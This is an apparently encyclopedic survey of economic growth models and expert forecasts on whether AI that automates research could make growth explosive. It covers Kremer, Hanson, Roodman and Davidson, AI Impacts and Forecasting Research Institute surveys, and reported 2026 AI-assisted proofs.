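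## 2019 to 2026: growth models in which AI restarts acceleration

In Jones's equation, growth fades once the number of researchers stops rising, unless machines can also do research. From about 2019, some futurists took that exception seriously. They accepted that progress had slowed since about 1970, but thought AI might soon make it faster than ever. Earlier, opposite sides of the dispute had held these two views.

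### Crawford and the missing revolutions

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a centre of the progress movement, at first rejected the stagnation thesis. *Technological stagnation* (Crawford 2021) recalls a test from Eric Weinstein, then an executive at Thiel's investment firm. Weinstein suggested taking the screens out of a room and asking how anyone could tell that it is not 1973. Crawford thought this proved little, because progress might be happening in factories and hospitals, and because setting aside the fastest-moving field makes the rest look slow.

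He changed his mind while compiling a timeline of major inventions in manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, medicine and information. Inventors transformed all six areas between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, but he found a comparable change after about 1970 only in information. By his rough count in *Technological stagnation*, the number of simultaneous technological revolutions had fallen from five to one, and he worried that it would fall to zero as computing matured.

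Such a count depends on how one divides up technology. Listing chips, the internet and mobile phones separately would give more revolutions after 1970. But Crawford's survey covers most of the economy, so it is harder to dismiss than a few examples such as the Concorde, and it agrees with the productivity figures.

By 2025, Crawford was asking in *If progress has stalled, we need to know why* whether the slowdown was a blip in a much longer acceleration or the start of a reversal. The answer depends on what caused the acceleration and whether that cause still operates.

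### The loop between people and ideas

The blogger Scott Alexander had proposed an answer in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He called the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Alexander began with von Foerster's doomsday equation and then turned from population to the world economy. In the estimates he used, the economy's doubling time shrank from the Stone Age until about 1960, on a trend that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century.

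His chart measures time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which can make events seem to converge on the present, as in Kurzweil's chart of milestones. Alexander reported a similar pattern with the size of the economy on the horizontal axis instead, which largely answers that objection.

The economist Michael Kremer had already turned the idea into a formal model. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, explains its two assumptions. More people have more ideas, and in a poor farming society better technology leads to more people instead of higher incomes. Let Y be output, A technology and N population. Land is fixed, and θ (theta) is its share in production:

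Y = A · N^(1−θ)

Suppose that population rises or falls until output per person equals the subsistence level, y. Then

N = (A/y)^(1/θ)

If θ is one half, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 2 percent more people. Now suppose that each person has the same chance of a useful idea, so that technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = c · N, and therefore growth rate of N = (c/θ) · N

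This is almost exactly the hyperbolic curve that von Foerster had fitted.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compared this prediction with population estimates going back to one million BC, which Equitable Growth reproduces. The last column below shows growth divided by population, allowing for the increase within each period, and its figures would all be the same if the model were exactly right.

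| Period | Population, millions | Growth a year | Growth a year per billion people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.125 to 4 | 0.0004% | 0.8% |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
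| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The growth rate rose about 2,000-fold over the whole period, while the last column varies by a factor of about 12. Kremer's model therefore gets the broad pattern right but misses many departures from it, such as the slow growth of the first millennium AD.

Kremer also had evidence independent of curve fitting. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Europe, Asia and Africa. When Europeans arrived thousands of years later, the regions that had started with more people generally had more advanced technology and denser populations, with Tasmania last. The model predicts this pattern, but there are only a few such regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

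#### How the loop broke

Families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output raised incomes instead of population. Machines multiplied people's physical work, but, as Alexander put it, "tractors can't invent things". In his account, faster growth no longer produced more inventors, and the acceleration ended.

The timing is only roughly right. Birth rates in the countries that did most of the world's research began to fall in the nineteenth century, well before growth slowed. American research effort also kept rising quickly after 1960. The broken loop explains why growth stopped accelerating better than it explains why growth fell around 1970.

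Alexander thought AI could restore the loop because people could turn money into researchers again. A richer economy could build more computers, run more AI researchers on them and become richer still. His argument assumes less here than Good's intelligence explosion, because the AI would not need to be much more intelligent than a person, only cheap enough to run in large numbers.

### When growth explodes

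AI that does research would not make growth explode in every case, because research also gets harder. In Jones's idea production function, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S · A^(−β), where S is research effort and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each 1 percent improvement in technology raises research effort by γ (gamma) percent, because AI researchers become more efficient or because a richer economy can afford more of them. Then

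growth rate of A = g₀ · (A/A₀)^(γ − β)

where g₀ and A₀ are the growth rate and level of technology at the start. If γ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with the level of technology and growth is explosive. If the two are equal, growth stays at g₀, and if γ is smaller, growth slows down. Jones's case of a fixed number of human researchers corresponds to a γ of zero. In Sandberg's equation, φ equals 1 + γ − β.

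For a numerical example, let technology start out growing at 5 percent a year, and let γ equal 1, so that doubling technology doubles research effort. If β is 0.5, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − 0.025t)²

and the formula reaches infinity after 40 years. If β is 2, the solution is a straight line:

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + 0.05t)

| Level of technology | Years needed if β = 0.5 | Years needed if β = 2 |
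| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times the start | 12 | 20 |
| 4 times | 20 | 60 |
| 8 times | 26 | 140 |
| 16 times | 30 | 300 |
| Infinite | 40 | Never |

Machines do the research in both columns. Growth explodes in one and fades in the other because of the difference in β.

#### Estimates for AI software

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply the same condition to AI software. They define the returns to software research as the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research devoted to it doubles. In the simple case above, this number is 1/β, so growth explodes if it exceeds 1. It is 2 in the explosive column and one half in the other.

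Two recent estimates put AI near the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cheryl Wu (2026) estimates how much a 1 percent improvement at each step of a feedback loop adds at the next, then multiplies these effects to see whether the improvement comes back larger than it began. By Wu's rough calculation, the loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration at present but seem to be getting stronger. Wu also allows that AI might get better at optimising the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at most economically valuable work, in which case rapid progress inside AI companies would do little for the rest of the economy.

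In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli assumes a fixed stock of computing power and a fixed number of people. Under these assumptions, a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to take over more research tasks and to use less computing power on the tasks it already does. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is right at the threshold, so a small error in measuring efficiency could reverse the forecast. The acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty in the result.

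#### The whole economy

For the American economy, Bloom, Jones and their colleagues put β at 3.1 in the final version of their study (the 2017 version had 3.4), much higher than in either column of the table. Growth could still explode if AI can replace workers in production as well as in research. To see why, replace the people in Kremer's formula with capital, K, meaning machines, buildings and computers:

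Y = A · K^(1−θ)

Here θ is the share of production that depends on inputs people cannot accumulate. If people keep reinvesting the same share of output, capital eventually rises by 1/θ percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology. If machines do the research and their number rises with capital, γ equals 1/θ, and growth explodes when

1/θ > β

Labour earns roughly 60 percent of income in the United States. If production still needs human workers, θ is at least 0.6 and γ at most about 1.7, which is too small to overcome a β of 3.1. If machines can do all the work and land and other natural resources account for 10 percent of production, γ is 10 and growth explodes.

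So a large fall in research productivity does not rule out an explosion, but AI that only does research may not be enough to cause one across the economy. The formula also assumes that scarce inputs keep the same share of production however scarce they become. Economists who stress bottlenecks, including Jones and Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), dispute this assumption.

### Hanson's growth modes

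Robin Hanson had reached a similar expectation from history, without a detailed theory of research. His 1998 paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* divided the history of world output into hunting, farming and industrial modes. The economy grew at a roughly constant rate within each mode, and growth jumped to a faster rate when one mode gave way to the next.

Hanson later gave the doubling times as about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. The last two rows below show what another jump of similar size would mean.

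| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 278 times faster |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times faster |
| Next mode, with the smaller jump | 3 months | 60 times faster |
| Next mode, with the larger jump | 20 days | 278 times faster |

With a doubling time of three months, the world economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. Hanson estimated the date by observing that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one began. That takes about eight doublings, or 120 years at the industrial rate, and the industrial mode had already lasted about a century when he wrote.

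Two jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, and Hanson's forecasts varied. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he forecast a mode within the next century that would double output in days, and called the evidence for it weak. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that a forecast with such a distant deadline was hardly a prediction, because most people who heard it would die before they could check it.

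One part of the model has matched later growth poorly. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson reported that the move from farming to industry seemed incomplete and that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, or growth of about 12 percent a year. World growth has since averaged roughly 3 percent, a doubling time of more than 20 years.

Hanson also built an economic model of machine intelligence. In a passage quoted by a reader of Overcoming Bias, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year without such machines and 45 percent with them, doubling every 18 months. That growth is still explosive but much slower than the historical pattern implies. Economists can examine each step of the model because its results follow from assumptions about machines and work, which they cannot do with a pattern of two jumps.

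In *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025), Crawford uses the same three eras and suggests that AI could begin a fourth, with sustained growth of at least 10 percent a year. He expects the transition to take decades, because people have to adapt AI to each new job using today's institutions. Earlier transitions were slow: farming spread at only about a kilometre a year, and horses still did most ploughing two centuries after the first steam engines.

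### Roodman, Davidson and Karnofsky

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned much of the work that brought these ideas to AI forecasters. It funds research on risks from AI and wanted to know whether explosive growth was realistic enough to plan for.

David Roodman, one of its advisers, returned to the long historical record in 2020. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* describes his debt to Kremer, who took population back a million years, and to Hanson, who did something similar for economic output. Most earlier writers had drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated every departure from it as an error. Roodman let chance affect growth at each moment, so that a plague or a burst of invention could change the whole path that followed:

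change in output = s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y + random shocks

Here s, δ and B are constants. If B is positive, growth tends to accelerate as the economy gets larger, though bad luck can delay this for a long time.

Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found that B was positive. In half of the model's simulated futures, output reached infinity by 2047. He did not believe this could happen, and took the result as a sign that the economy might be less stable than its steady modern growth suggests. When he added natural resources that could run out, the simulated economy could also collapse.

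The slowdown since about 1970 fits this model poorly. Roodman noted that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody could be sure whether this one would. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly finds that extending the long-run trend implies enormous growth in the coming century, but that growth in the last half-century fell far behind that trend. The model leaves out the fall in birth rates, and if that is what broke the feedback loop, older data are a poor guide to when growth will accelerate again.

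Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, addressed this problem in a 2021 report on whether AI could drive explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing more than 30 percent a year. Roodman's model implied an even chance of such growth by 2043, but Davidson did not rely on that date. He contrasted a "standard story", in which output per person keeps growing at about the 2 percent a year that leading economies have averaged for 150 years, with an "explosive story" based on the longer record. He also considered an "ignorance story", in which nobody understands growth well enough to rely on either trend.

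Davidson then examined a range of growth models and found that many produced explosive growth if AI could replace human workers widely enough. Output would again create more of everything needed for further growth, including labour in the form of AI. He put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. This conclusion is cautious but startling compared with ordinary economic forecasts, which rarely consider growth above a few percent.

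Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, popularised both studies in his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*. He used Roodman's long-run chart to argue that people today live in an exceptional period, and Davidson's report to argue that AI could make growth explosive within their lifetimes. Karnofsky helped run the organisation that employed Davidson and published both studies, so agreement among Roodman, Davidson and Karnofsky is weaker support than three independent conclusions would be.

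In *This Can't Go On*, part of the series, Karnofsky calculated what would happen if the economy kept growing by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years:

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

The economy would then be larger than today's by a factor greater than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Karnofsky concluded that today's growth rate cannot be normal in the long run, and that growth must eventually slow, or speed up and hit limits sooner. The calculation is convincing over thousands of years, but it does not show that explosive growth this century is more likely than a gradual slowdown, so dissenters such as Modis could use it equally well.

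### Are the ancient data good enough?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the historical argument. He argued that estimates of ancient population and output were too unreliable to show whether growth had followed a hyperbola or had jumped a few times and stayed fairly steady in between.

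The growth rate in Kremer's figures depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. His figures rise from 170 million in that year to 265 million in 1000, or about 0.04 percent a year. If the population in the year 1 was actually 85 million, the growth rate was about 0.11 percent, and if it was 340 million, population fell. An error of this size is possible because nobody counted the whole world in the year 1. Estimates of output also require a guess about how much each person produced.

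Better statistics cannot solve this. In the discussion of Garfinkel's criticism, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that people may learn little more from elaborate mathematics than from an informal argument. But he defended his decision to model chance explicitly, arguing that if a researcher says only that history follows some curve plus unspecified errors, any curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline.

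Bad data also weaken the case against a hyperbola. Slow growth in the first millennium, one of the main departures from smooth acceleration, could be an error in the estimates. Removing the doubtful figures leaves both sides with less evidence, and the choice between them then depends heavily on how one interprets the Industrial Revolution. Alexander, following Christiano, saw it as a continuation of the old trend in total output, with incomes beginning to rise because output was growing faster than population could. Garfinkel thought it looked more like a sudden change with its own causes.

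Poor data do not put the acceleration itself in doubt. Crawford's chapter *The Flywheel* (2025) repeats a calculation by the economist Paul Romer. Suppose that average income was $40,000 in 2000 and had always grown by 2 percent a year. A thousand years earlier it would have been

40,000 / 1.02^1000 ≈ $0.0001

If growth had always been as fast as it is now, people would once have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year. Nobody could survive on that, so growth must once have been much slower. This calculation doesn't require ancient statistics, but it also doesn't show whether growth accelerated along a hyperbola, in a series of jumps or in a single jump.

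The shape of past growth affects what one should expect next. If a single feedback loop produced a hyperbola, restoring the loop should bring acceleration back. If growth jumped for separate reasons, AI would have to be a change on the scale of farming or industry, and the size of the earlier jumps would be little help in predicting the size of this one. The case for AI-driven growth would then have to rest on what AI can do and on the returns to research, both of which people can measure now.

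### From automated research to the whole economy

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI built the case mainly on what AI could do. They gave three reasons why AI able to replace most human labour could make the economy grow about ten times as fast:

- More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more ideas as well as more goods, restoring the old loop.
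- People can build computers much faster than a human population can grow, so the number of AI workers could rise quickly even without new ideas.
- If machines took over a large share of tasks within a few years, output would rise steeply during the change.

The last two do not require the high returns to research that the loop needs, although the third would bring only a temporary burst of growth.

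Erdil and Besiroglu then weighed nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to prevent explosive growth on their own, but that the evidence did not justify high confidence. Discover's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* notes that electricity, cheap air travel and computing were all revolutionary, but other constraints kept each from producing a jump like the Industrial Revolution.

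In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones studied the conditions under which AI could lead to a singularity. According to Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?*, they found that growth keeps accelerating only if machines automate invention completely. If people still have to do important parts of it, growth settles at a steady rate.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports a very different threshold. In its model, growth reaches twice its usual rate when machines do 8 percent of tasks in every sector, and becomes explosive at 13 percent. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because the difficulty of chip research has risen much more slowly than that of other research.

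Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the models combine tasks. If a vast improvement in one task can make up for slow progress in the others, automating a small share can be enough. If every task is essential, the slowest ones eventually limit growth. Neither threshold indicates how soon growth would respond, since companies would still have to build the computers and put them to work.

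In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out how AI might affect the economy by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly GDP growth. In their extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. That is only half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, even though machines do far more than 13 percent of cognitive work. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, published the paper, but the scenarios show the consequences of different assumptions, without any judgment about which is likely.

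Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University known for a theory of growth before and after the Industrial Revolution, addresses the lack of visible acceleration so far. In *The Third Great Transition* (2026), he argues that steady productivity growth can hide the approach of a sudden change. As the technological frontier moves forward, a given advance in AI adds less relative to existing knowledge. AI capability and technology can therefore grow at the same rate for a long time while productivity growth stays constant.

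Meanwhile, AI in Galor's model keeps improving in absolute terms until it crosses a threshold beyond which it can innovate without people. The old growth rate is then no longer stable, and the economy moves either to a much higher steady rate or to growth that keeps accelerating. Galor compares the change to the arrival of farming and of industry, though his model, unlike Hanson's modes, includes an explicit cause for the jump.

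This could explain why stagnation and an approaching acceleration can look alike in the productivity figures. It also makes the theory hard to test before the change happens, since both Galor and a dissenter would predict ordinary growth until then. A better early test would be to measure what share of research AI can complete without human help, and whether that share is approaching 100%.

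## 2016 to 2026: what surveys show and what changed minds

Since 2016, researchers have measured opinion on accelerating change directly, mostly by asking AI specialists what would happen if machines did the research. The typical specialist expects technology to advance much faster eventually but is unsure whether this would happen within a few years. Economists expect a far smaller effect on growth, even if AI improves rapidly. These views changed little until 2026, when AI solved mathematical problems decades before the surveyed researchers had expected it to.

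### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked respondents to its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* how likely a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. AI Impacts repeated the question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

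| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| **About even or higher** | **51%** | **54%** | **53%** |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

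With 299 answers, the margin of error on the last total is about 6 percentage points, so the three surveys show no real change.

In the 2023 survey, 29 percent of AI researchers rated the argument for an intelligence explosion in a category wholly above even odds, and 47 percent chose one wholly below. The rest answered "about even", a category that starts at 41 percent. The share who thought the argument more likely right than wrong could therefore be anywhere from 29 to 53 percent, depending on what the middle group had in mind. People often mistakenly cite the 53 percent, which includes everyone in that group, as the share who thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not.

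The wording also makes the argument easier to accept, because respondents judged whether the loop "could" have this effect if AI did nearly all research. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do so could still agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) concluded from the 2023 answers that the median respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration but considered it a serious possibility.

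AI Impacts asked other respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then estimated the chance that technology would afterwards improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. In all three surveys, the median answers were 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty.

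These answers fit the first question fairly well. If the speed-up were equally likely to begin in any year, a 20 percent chance within two years would imply 43 percent within five, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years would imply 24 percent within five. As far as AI researchers have a consensus, it is that machines able to do everything would eventually make progress about ten times faster. They disagree about whether the speed-up would take a few years or a few decades to arrive.

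#### Who answered

The respondents had recently published papers at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in one journal. They were not futurists. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, reports that only about 10 percent called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew respondents from two conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published in six venues, offered each person $50, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. It gave each person a random selection of questions, so only 299 answered the one about the explosion argument.

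This is a much better sample than the email lists and conferences of the early singularity movement. But knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and small changes in wording changed the answers greatly. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance only by 2116 that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which should mean almost the same thing. Respondents who named a year for a given probability also put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

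The predicted date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. Over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Answers about an intelligence explosion stayed the same. The new systems seem to have led AI researchers to expect capable machines sooner, but not to expect them to have a larger effect on the pace of progress.

#### What extra researchers are worth

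One of AI Impacts' less-noticed questions bears on how an explosion would work. It asked how much less AI would have advanced over the past decade with half the research effort. The median answer was 30 percent less in 2016 and 25 percent less in 2022. Suppose that the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda). The 2022 answer then gives

0.5^λ = 0.75, and therefore λ ≈ 0.415

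To make progress ten times as fast, research effort would have to grow by a factor of

10^(1/0.415) ≈ 257

The 2016 answer gives a factor of about 90. Either increase is far beyond any plausible growth in the number of human researchers, but AI may make it possible because a company can run many copies of one system. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it extrapolates from an opinion about halving the workforce to a change hundreds of times larger. It also assumes that AI systems would do research at human speed and that computing power would not limit them.

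#### Later evidence on AI researchers

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog had still not listed any in January 2026. So the latest published answers to the question about an intelligence explosion date from October 2023, before almost all of the AI progress that the dispute is now mainly about.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a more recent but smaller study, based on interviews with people who work at leading AI companies or have published on AI that improves itself. They too disagreed about whether and when an intelligence explosion would happen, so the division does not come only from researchers who have never thought about the question.

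### Economists, AI experts and superforecasters

AI Impacts never defined "the rate of global technological improvement", so nobody can say exactly what would count as a tenfold increase. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking about economic statistics. Karger and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

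Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Nearly all software jobs that take five days; drive wherever people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most mental and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14% |

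The other groups gave similar answers, with superforecasters putting the chance of rapid progress at 13 percent and the public at 18 percent. All the scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

Respondents next forecast American economic growth, first all things considered and then assuming rapid progress. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for the five years ending around each date.

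| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economy had grown by about 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years. None of the groups expects growth to accelerate much overall, and none forecasts anything near the 30 percent that Davidson called explosive, even if AI can do nearly everything by 2030. Economists cited slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips, among other reasons. Still, the 3.5 percent growth they forecast under rapid progress would double the economy in 20 years instead of 28, and by 2050 output would be 25 percent higher than in their ordinary forecast.

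The forecasts of total factor productivity (TFP) bear more directly on technological progress. TFP was growing about 1 percent a year when the survey began. In the rapid scenario, all four groups expected growth of about 2 percent by 2030 and 2.2 to 2.5 percent by 2050. That would be acceleration in the strict sense, and faster growth than in most of the past century, but well short of a tenfold increase, which would mean about 10 percent a year. AI researchers and economists may therefore disagree strongly about the effects of advanced AI. They may also have different things in mind, since technology could advance ten times as fast in laboratories while much less of that progress showed up in productivity statistics.

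#### Where the economists disagree

Karger and colleagues also tested whether economists differ mainly about AI or about its effects. They started from a standard rule that splits the variance of a forecast, a measure of its spread, into two parts:

variance of growth = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part into individual uncertainty and disagreement between economists. The table adds together the two kinds of individual uncertainty.

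| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects of AI was therefore over fifty times as important as disagreement about the speed of AI progress. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that disagreements about the economics of AI are mostly about how capable it will become. It fits the idea that many current dissenters accept fast progress in AI but doubt that the rest of the economy will follow.

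The result depends heavily on how little growth the economists expect in the rapid scenario. A quarter of them gave that scenario a probability of at most 6.7 percent, and another quarter gave it at least 20 percent. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, a 13.3-point difference in probability changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. For someone who expects 30 percent growth from rapid progress, the same difference changes it by more than 3 points. Disagreement about AI looks unimportant mainly because almost nobody in the sample expected explosive growth.

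Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only about 3 percent completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, with little effect. They suspect that respondents stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey screen displayed those rates prominently.

#### Are three scenarios enough?

The Forecasting Research Institute uses similar scenarios in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts and superforecasters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress, including AI that can write songs as good as a record label's and household robots that load dishwashers. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable answer.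 The choice of scenarios could also have influenced other respondents, because people tend to treat the middle of a range as the sensible estimate.

One of the panel report's authors replied that respondents chose the scenario closest to their expectations, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The range of scenarios may still have influenced the answers, as changes in wording had large effects in AI Impacts' surveys. Ruling this out would require a second version of the question with a lower floor.

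Panelists had also predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute at first reported these shares as probabilities. The two differ because a panelist who predicts that 30 percent will choose a scenario may be almost certain of that figure or only slightly confident in it. The institute corrected the wording in December 2025.

Neither objection much weakens the growth forecasts under rapid progress, because respondents took that scenario as given. But the scenarios combine abilities that have not advanced together. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Household robots had shown no comparable progress. In 2030, AI might match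 the rapid scenario in mathematics and the slow one in housework. The range of scenarios is also limited at the top because, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, people who expect an intelligence explosion may imagine something well beyond the rapid scenario.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

Some of these forecasts concerned specific tasks and can already be checked. In 2023 AI researchers gave even odds that by about 2050 AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a foundation offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2025, a year before AI solved such a problem, experts on the institute's panel estimated the chance of it happening by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81 percent and another quarter only 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

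Forecasts about programming were also too low. The panel's median expert expected the best AI to solve 33 percent of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed.

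Experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics but overestimated its progress in handling clothes. In 2016 the median researcher gave even odds that within five and a half years a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant. In 2023 researchers were still forecasting when this would happen.

Some forecasters did anticipate the recent pace of progress. Participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every cognitive task was 2030. These volunteers were probably more interested in fast progress than the average AI researcher, but that did not make their benchmark forecasts less accurate.

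By the spring of 2026 the institute's panel had raised its estimate of AI's likely importance by 2040. Panelists used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in April and May 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture.

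The change was modest. About three quarters of the panelists stayed within a point of their earlier answer, and the median expert still didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) until 2050. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that does nearly all the non-physical tasks of every occupation better than most professionals. The survey closed on 11 May, before most of the year's major proofs.

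### A year of proofs

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. In November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems.

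OpenAI found the Navier–Stokes proof by running about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that work on their own, for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would have taken one agent a century. The proof is especially relevant to acceleration because the models in the previous section require this kind of increase in research effort, although many of the agents may have duplicated one another's work.

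It is less clear whether the proof shows that AI can supply the original idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that certain formulas cannot be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. This result did not depend on a single company's account. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

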